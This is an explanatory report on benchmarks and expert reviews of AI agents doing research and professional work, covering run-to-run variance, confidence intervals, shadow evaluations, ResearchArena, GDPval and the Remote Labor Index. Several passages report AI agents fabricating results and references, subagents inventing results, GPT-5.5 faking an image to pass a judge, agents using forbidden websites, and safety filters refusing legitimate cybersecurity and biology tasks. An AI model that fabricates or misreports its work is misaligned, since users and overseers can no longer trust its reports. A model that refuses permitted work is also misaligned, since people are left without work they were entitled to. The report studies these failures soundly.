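Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and an early choice can affect everything after it. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

- its chance of success in one attempt is p
- its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- its chance of success in all k attempts is pᵏ.

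If an agent has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it succeeds on a single attempt 50% of the time, at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, and on all three attempts 12.5% of the time. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 50% on all three measures. An employer would find the second agent much easier to work with once they knew which tasks it could do.

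Success in all k attempts is the most relevant of these measures for work that nobody will check. Sharma and colleagues cite HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, on which the worst of 16 attempts scored a third lower than the average.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows how much an agent's results can vary even when software does all the scoring. The researchers chose five machine-learning papers from leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scripts that measured the results. In each run, the agent had to invent and test a method that beat the strongest older one, with 12 hours and $10 of model use. Garikaparthi and colleagues used the original scripts partly because they think superficial novelty can fool model judges.

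An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. It beat the older method in one of the 15 runs, and on average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of a task's parts. The same results give three different success rates:

| Definition of success | Result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 of 15 runs (6.7%) |
| At least one of three attempts | 1 of 5 tasks (20%) |
| All three attempts | 0 of 5 tasks |

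The successful run, on explaining a model's predictions from time series, also scored higher overall than the published paper. But the reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of a 31% gain over the older method on one measure and an 8% shortfall on the other.

Choosing the best attempt changes partial scores just as much. The agent's average score relative to the published papers' results was 0.39 over all its runs and 0.76 when only the best run on each task counted. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, its average accuracy was 31% and its best was 80%, still below the older method's 87%. A research team could fairly use the higher figures because it could use the scripts to identify the best run, but a client with three consulting reports has no such script for choosing among them.

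Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. Some failures resulted from a single mistake. In a version that let the agent run several jobs at once, the agent took empty log files as a sign of failure, cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes and scored zero.

Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24 on the same tasks and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, but Garikaparthi and colleagues don't report how much either score varied between runs. Runs of the GPT-5 agent differed so much that the gap between Claude Code and Codex is weak evidence that one is better. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the 1-in-15 result is not a guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

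### Confidence intervals

The number of tasks limits how precisely a benchmark can measure a pass rate. If an agent passes a share p̂ of n tasks, one standard 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

On the consulting benchmark, an agent with 11 acceptable reports out of 70 has a pass rate of 15.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 26%. An agent with 9 out of 70 has a pass rate of 12.9%, with an interval of about 7% to 23%. If these were the true rates, reliably telling the two agents apart would take roughly 2,300 tasks per agent.

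Comparing agents task by task is usually better than comparing the intervals around their pass rates, because both agents face the same easy and hard tasks. Only tasks that exactly one agent passes help show which is better. The published totals imply that o3 passed 7 to 11 tasks that Gemini failed, and Gemini passed two fewer that o3 failed. This is no real evidence of a difference between them.

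For ResearchGym, the formula gives an interval of roughly 1% to 30%, which is too narrow because it treats the 15 runs as separate tasks when there were only five tasks. More runs on those five would give a better estimate of how often the agent succeeds on them, but little information about how it would do on a new task.

GPT-Rosalind's 36.1% pass rate on LifeSciBench's 750 tasks has a confidence interval of about 33% to 40%, which is clearly above GPT-5.5's 25.7%. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were included. If the judge wrongly passed 6% of failing answers, it would inflate the pass rate by about 4 points, more than the margin of error, and adding thousands of tasks would not remove that bias.

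## When experts judge a whole research project

More tasks and more accurate judges give a more precise measure of how well agents meet a rubric's criteria. But experts have to write those criteria before the agent starts, and in open-ended research a lot depends on decisions the agent makes as it works. It has to choose an approach, notice if that approach has failed, and produce a result that other researchers care about.

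A rubric writer can list what a good study using a familiar approach should contain. But some of those criteria may not apply if the agent takes another approach, and none of them will cover a flaw in a conclusion the writer didn't anticipate. General criteria, such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" or "the result is important", would cover these cases but leave the hardest judgments to the grader. Some researchers therefore have experts read the finished project and judge it as a whole.

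### Two questions from unpublished papers

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues introduced shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

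The Personas paper is about personality traits in language models. Training a model to sound cheerful, for example, changes its internal parameters, or weights. The agent had to find out whether such changes work like positions in a "trait space", so that researchers could measure and combine them and use them to control a model's behavior.

The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

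Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for running experiments on graphics processors (GPUs), a virtual machine and web access. The agents had five days, and the researchers added a sixth after both submitted drafts that fell short of acceptance in their own reviews. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any point. They could request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The researchers fixed a software bug and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no advice specific to either question.

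### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the agent's Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the one on TabPFN.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall grade | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
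| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, and Nguyen considered this alarm a copy of existing methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

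Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the five traits it studied, and that its way of measuring them was potentially circular, because it trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. The agent's results also weakened the case for its method of changing the weights, which, at equal capacity, worked no better than an existing technique that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs.

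But both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the hundreds of GPU hours of experiments that the agents ran without trouble, and both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Africa also thought one minor finding was significant. Training a model on harmful advice can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

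The TabPFN paper could have earned a lot of points under a plausible rubric. It tested several signals, compared its alarm with published methods and came with code to reproduce its results. Nguyen said it did an "excellent job" of stating its limitations. Unless the rubric required supported conclusions for a pass, the paper might have lost only a few points for its central mistake.

### How the projects went wrong

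Both agents narrowed their projects very early, according to their logs. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It never changed direction after that and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, with experiments too small to be conclusive, so the ideas they kept tended to be the least interesting.

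Kirgis and colleagues group the problems into five failure modes. Some would be much easier than others to cover with a criterion written in advance.

| Failure mode | Example | Could a criterion written in advance detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what is publishable | Claims based on hand-picked or artificial data | Partly, but the grader must decide what data would be adequate |
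| Uncreative responses to flaws | Answering criticism of the design by adding caveats | Unlikely, and the caveats might earn points |
| Failure to backtrack | No new approach after the first 14 hours | Only if graders also read the logs |
| Poor awareness of resources | More than half of the model credits left unspent | Yes, from usage records |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers over the nine-page limit | Yes |

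The last two failures are easy to check but matter less, because a nine-page version of the TabPFN paper would have had the same faulty argument.

Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found. It called the Personas traits "hand-picked", as Africa did. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

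To check whether the earlier problems came from the model or its software, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were still too small and that it made no new contribution.

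### Two papers and their authors

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The Wilson interval for no successes in two attempts runs from 0% to 66%. Leading conferences reject most human submissions too, and one that accepts 30% would reject both of two typical human papers about half the time (0.7² = 49%). Better evidence comes from the reasons for the rejections and from the logs, which show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions and by models from two companies.

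The graders are a more serious concern because Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own solutions to the same problems and were coauthors of the study. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A reviewer who had never seen the original paper could not have made this criticism.

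Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released most of the material so that other experts can judge. Their reply is persuasive for the specific criticisms. Anyone can check whether a few failed signals prove that none exists, and the reviewing subagent made a similar objection without seeing the original paper. Africa's 3 out of 4 for originality also suggests that he did not mark everything down. Bias would be a bigger problem with a borderline paper, where a preference for one's own approach could decide the grade. It would be better in such cases to have outside specialists grade the agent's paper and the original without knowing which was which.

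The core researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Before the experiments, they asked twelve coauthors for predictions. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. But the agents handled all the engineering except for one software bug, so the study did not simply confirm what its authors expected.

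Another objection is that the agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to present failures as findings. A human researcher with no good result after six days could say so and keep working. The original authors had also worked for months and used far more computing power. More time might not have helped the agents much, though, since both Claude agents stopped with credits left.

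Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their published results are for models from mid-2026, which newer models have since surpassed.

### What an acceptance proves

Blind peer review avoids the problem of graders knowing that an AI wrote the paper. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a paper by its Zochi system got into the main proceedings of ACL, a conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

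These results show that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers will accept, but not how often it can do so, unless the developer reveals every submission, as Sakana did with its three. If each paper an agent writes has a 5% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, a developer who submits 20 papers has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who submits 60 has a 95% chance. If the developer announces only the successes, readers can't distinguish this agent from one whose papers are nearly always accepted.

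Reviewers also disagree a great deal about papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Those two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24. Then both accept 13 papers, and each rejects 12 of the other's 25 choices, or almost half. Their 76% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, lower than the 0.45 for the two consultants who each accepted 15 of 100 reports.

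A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence about a paper, whoever wrote it. Reviewers may also have only a few hours for each paper and little expertise in its exact topic. NeurIPS does not expect them to check every line. Africa and Nguyen knew their subjects far better, but few people have that knowledge, so the method is hard to apply to hundreds of papers.

### A hundred and seventeen papers

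ResearchArena covers more papers in less depth. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write papers in 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. Each agent made three attempts per area, which gave 117 papers. The agents received only an area and some short guidelines, and had to come up with an idea, run experiments and write the paper. The papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $9 each, so a developer could produce the 60 papers in the acceptance example for about $540.

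Zhang and colleagues first scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool from the shadow evaluations, which reads only the manuscript. They also used it to score 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025 for comparison. The tool gives a score but no decision, so they read each review and classified it as favoring acceptance or rejection. Two people then compared each agent's papers with its code, results and cited sources.

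| Papers | Average score (0–10) | Reviews favoring acceptance | Results that don't match the experiments | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% | | |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% | | |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 41% | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 5% | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns give the share of each agent's papers with the problem.

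Claude Code's average score was slightly higher than the 5.42 that a typical human submission would get, given ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%. But the written reviews favored acceptance for a smaller share of Claude Code's papers than of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

The score that agents relied on in the shadow evaluations is a poor guide to quality anyway. ICLR's human reviewers gave accepted papers 1.52 points more than rejected ones on average, but the tool gave them only 0.25 more. Judging by how widely its scores vary, it would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

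Reviews based only on the manuscript also favored Claude Code, which scored half a point higher than Codex but was about six times as likely to report results that didn't match its experiments. When the three agents reviewed all the agent-written papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, leaving them almost level. Some of that drop may reflect stricter reviewers rather than the extra evidence. The agents also reviewed their own papers, and they didn't review the human-written ones, whose scores might have dropped too.

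Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Their human inspection focused on honesty rather than novelty, because anyone can verify whether a reported number matches a results file. The inspection therefore provides strong evidence on fabrication but weaker evidence on whether the ideas were worth pursuing. The main strength of having Africa and Nguyen as reviewers was that they could judge the ideas.

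Both studies found agents drawing conclusions from experiments too small to support them. Codex, the most honest agent in ResearchArena, often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no fabricated results in their agents' final papers, although the main agent had caught five cases of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results. These agents ran on a newer model than those in ResearchArena and spent over $1,000 of credits on each paper, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the model, the money or the extra checking kept fabricated results out of the final papers.

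### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A stronger model than those in either study also showed poor research judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

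In November, METR published its latest results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. This is a demanding test of research judgment because the model has to decide what is worth measuring, and the people scoring its ideas make such decisions for a living.

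Press accounts differ on whether METR's staff found any of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, says they found none useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, METR's earlier measurements on tasks with checkable answers had shown that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months.

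If experts rejected every design, the result would be hard to interpret without a human baseline, because experienced researchers discard most of their own ideas too. Experts could provide that baseline by judging a mix of human and model proposals without knowing who wrote each one.

METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model it has assessed, a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

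## How agents compare with professionals on the same work

GPT-Rosalind's 36.1% pass rate on LifeSciBench would be little help in deciding whether the model could replace a scientist, even if every grade were right, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often scientists pass on the same questions. The model would be close to scientists' level if they passed 40% of the time, but far behind if they passed 90%. Scientists' pass rate could well be low, since even a sensible answer can fail, as in the tissue-analysis task.

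How agents compare with professionals also depends on the test conditions. A scientist with 20 minutes per question will do worse than one with a day, and an immunologist will probably do worse on a gene-editing question than a specialist in that field. It also matters whether people may use AI tools and whether the baseline is their average or best attempt.

### Which benchmarks include people

Many benchmarks report some kind of human result, but professionals have rarely done the tasks under the same conditions as the agents.

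| Benchmark | Human result |
|---|---|
| PaperBench | Scores for people on 3 of the 20 papers |
| GDPval | One professional's deliverable for each task |
| Remote Labor Index | One professional's deliverable for each project |
| TASTE | An estimate of how often researchers agree with the labels |
| ResearchGym | The results in the published papers |
| ResearchArena | Scores for human-written papers on other questions |
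| LifeSciBench, FrontierScience's research track, ResearchRubrics, the consulting benchmark | None |

PaperBench grades people and agents with the same rubric. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead use a professional's work as the standard the agent has to match.

### PaperBench

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write code that reproduces the results. It can't see the rubric or use the authors' code. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden websites. They then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, so an agent couldn't earn credit for results it had typed in.

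One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. The rubric is a tree, and its top requirement is that the code reproduce the paper's main contributions. Each contribution is split into smaller requirements, and those are split again until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only the smallest requirements, and each larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

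Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1. The first is split into 4 equally weighted requirements and the second into 40. Each of the 4 is worth 18.75% of the total (3/4 × 1/4), while each of the 40 is worth about 0.6% (1/4 × 1/40). An agent that met only the 40 would meet 91% of the requirements but score 25%. Dividing each contribution's weight among its own requirements keeps a long list of minor details from outweighing the main result.

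Some requirements are graded on whether the code looks correct, others on whether it ran, and others on whether its results match the paper's. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version that grades only whether the code looks correct and 24.4% on the full benchmark. With simpler software that let the model stop at any time, its full-benchmark score fell to 13.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the simpler software, scoring 21.0% compared with 16.1%. Any comparison between a model and people is therefore partly a test of the software around the model.

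Eight people took part in the human baseline, and three of them independently attempted each of four papers. They chose from the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks with about the same computing equipment as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of those attempts stopped at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison covers only three papers. On those three, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

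Most of these choices favor the human participants. The human score comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs. If attempts at the same paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would score about 8 points above the average attempt, and the average participant would score about 33%.

The time limit matters even more. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it only after 24 hours. With the 12-hour limit that Starace and colleagues used for their main experiment, o1 would have scored higher than the people.

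The baseline also shows how strict the rubrics are. The best human attempts at the three papers averaged 41.4%, for a total of 124.2. Two scores of 70% would total 140, so at least two of the three attempts would have failed under LifeSciBench's 70% rule.

Current models are far stronger than o1, so its 26.6% is only of historical interest. The human score is also out of date, because people who can use AI assistants would presumably do better with the ones available in late 2026.

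### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. The published results use 220 of these, half of which took a professional five hours or less.

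An expert in the occupation compares a model's deliverable with the professional's without being told which is which, and each comparison takes more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok's deliverables occasionally included its name.

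On the benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in October 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. The paper's cost analysis lists win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on the same benchmark.

More recent scores usually come from GDPval-AA, a derivative of GDPval that ranks models by comparing them with each other. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, with a rating of 1730. These ratings can show that one model beats another, but they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals unless the professionals' work is rated on the same scale.

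An agent as good as the professional would win or tie slightly more than 50% of the time, because ties count for both. If two equally good workers tie on 10% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each wins or ties 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore a little more than 2.4 points short of equality.

The human deliverable also has an advantage, because it comes from real work that the task's author knew well. A second professional who saw only the written request might lose to it more than half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report testing this, so it is unclear whether a typical newcomer to the task would score above or below 47.6%.

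The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, a kappa of about 0.42 if ties are ignored. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's deliverable in 23% of their ratings. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, but an average over 1,980 of them is much steadier.

Appearance also affected the results. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Its win rate rose by about five percentage points when its instructions were changed in several ways, including telling it to check its files for such faults. These faults would matter to a client, but they might not matter to a reader who wants to know whether GPT-5 can do financial analysis.

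### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, product designs, animated videos and data analysis. Most came from experienced workers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold samples of their past work along with the client's brief and files. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

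The researchers tried writing a rubric for each project but gave up because an agent's work could satisfy the individual criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Instead, three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's deliverable in place of the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

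The evaluators' scale has no grade for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still acceptable. The lowest grade is for work that a client would reject, and the next is for work that satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, so evaluators have to decide for themselves where to put anything in between.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Rates have since risen quickly:

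| Model | Automation rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Mid-2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the 41.3% rate, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the other two November rates. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for 41.3% is about 35% to 48%, well above the next-best model's rate.

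Better models explain only part of the increase. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it judged the work good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. An agent that can't open its own 3D model to check it is at a disadvantage to a freelancer who can.

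Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly every deliverable in the 2025 test was a failure. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% would agree 94.2% of the time (0.03² + 0.97²). It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every deliverable marked as a success. The best model now passes about two-fifths of the projects, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative.

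The evaluators also took only 11.4 minutes on average. That is enough time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client requested, as happened in the early tests, but it may not be enough to find a wrong formula in a large spreadsheet. Errors that are hard to spot will matter more as the obvious ones disappear.

A model judge can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety adjusted a judge until it matched the human results for older models, then used it on newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, which a judge can catch only by opening the 3D file.

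### Why the results differ so much

In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, even though both benchmarks used paid work and compared GPT-5's output with a professional's.

| | PaperBench | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | At least several days | Median 5 hours | Median 11.5 hours |
| What the agent gets | The paper and clarifications | A detailed request and files | The client's brief and files |
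| Standard | A fixed rubric | One professional's work | One professional's work and a client's likely decision |
| Known human score | 41.4% on three papers | None for a second professional | None for a second professional |
| Cost of a disastrous error | The points for that requirement | One loss | One failed project |

Task length alone can't account for the 37-point gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took professionals under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the models tested in mid-2026 did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Agents can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art or coding, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

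The kind of work probably explains more. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas much of the Remote Labor Index is video, audio and 3D design. In the 2025 tests, about 18% of agents' deliverables on the index had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and web-based charts. GPT-5 would almost certainly have scored much lower on GDPval if the tasks had been architectural models.

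Agents also do better when someone has already worked out what the task requires. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5's results got worse. A colleague in the same office might know these things without being told. Missing context is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks, because the freelance projects also came with complete briefs. But it is a reason to expect agents to do worse in an actual office than on either benchmark.

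The same work can score differently depending on whether graders compare it with a professional's or only ask if it is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called the work "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23% they judged it better than the professional's, and in most of the rest they found it acceptable but not as good. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29) and roughly 80% were usable, about twice its win rate.

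This estimate is generous because nobody checked the winning deliverables for serious faults in the same way. Still, it shows that the share of deliverables good enough to use can differ greatly from the share that match the professional's work. It also makes the 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index more striking, because judging GDPval deliverables by a fixed standard of usability instead of by comparison would widen the gap between the two benchmarks. This again suggests that the projects themselves are the main cause of the gap.

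Comparing an agent with one professional also makes the standard depend on that person's work. Freelancers are unlikely to sell samples of their worst work, so the standard on the Remote Labor Index may be above average. A fixed rubric avoids this problem but can demand more than most professionals deliver, as the human score of 41.4% on PaperBench shows. Having a second professional do a sample of the tasks would help with either design. For example, Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index would be about two-thirds of the human rate if second freelancers matched the originals on 60% of projects, but less than half if they matched them on 95%.

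None of the three benchmarks gives extra weight to catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, or about 1 in 55 of all its deliverables, were catastrophic, meaning that using them could cause serious harm, such as through a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Each counted the same as a loss over untidy formatting. On PaperBench, an agent that makes a fatal mistake loses only the points for the requirements it affects. An agent could therefore match professionals on all three benchmarks and still be much more or much less dangerous to rely on. To find out, researchers would also need to know how often professionals make catastrophic mistakes, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't have experts rate the human deliverables for that.

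### Scores without a human comparison

GDPx has 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields, including law, biology and materials science. At the start of November 2026, Kan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

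These numbers are low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models rarely solve. The scoring lowers them further. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, where an answer passes or fails as a whole. Kan and colleagues use partial credit in those two fields when they want to distinguish between models. Some models also lose points because their safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. A refusal is a failure for someone who needs the work done, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

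The GDPx leaderboard ranks only AI models. Its tasks span fields as different as law and chip design, so the right human baseline would be specialists working in their own fields. The best agent solved 19.3% of the tasks, which would be far behind specialists if they solved 90%, but close if the tasks were so hard that they solved only 25% in the time allowed. Ranking the models doesn't show how any of them compares with a person, though GDPx may well be better than GDPval at ranking the strongest ones, as Kan and colleagues argue.

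The same is true of Agents' Last Exam. Scoring by code is more consistent than a client's judgment, but it tests whether the output matches a reference file, not whether a client would accept the work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch sets for its own staff. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for employees.

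For an employer, this test is more relevant than a comparison with an unknown freelancer. But employees don't always meet their employer's standard either. Grading a sample of their past work with the same rubrics, without telling the graders who did it, would show how often employees fall short.

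## What a success rate implies for replacing or assisting a professional

An agent that falls short of an employer's standard may still save employees time. This depends on how often its work is good enough, how long the work takes to check, and how much extra work its failures cause.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose that a task takes a professional H hours, and that briefing an agent and checking its answer take V hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails the professional does the whole task by hand. The expected time is then

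V + (1 − p)H,

which is less than H only if p is greater than V/H.

If a task takes a professional 4 hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 1 hour, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save time overall. At GPT-Rosalind's 36% on LifeSciBench, checking each attempt and redoing the failures would take an average of 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.56 hours per task, a saving of 26 minutes. At o3's 15.7% on the consulting benchmark, it would take 4.37 hours, so the professional would be faster without the agent. Neither benchmark measured checking time, so these results only illustrate the calculation.

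Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval. Experts estimated that the average task took them 404 minutes, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, so the break-even success rate is about 27%. They counted a deliverable as a success only if it beat the professional's.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model's time only | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts |
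|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
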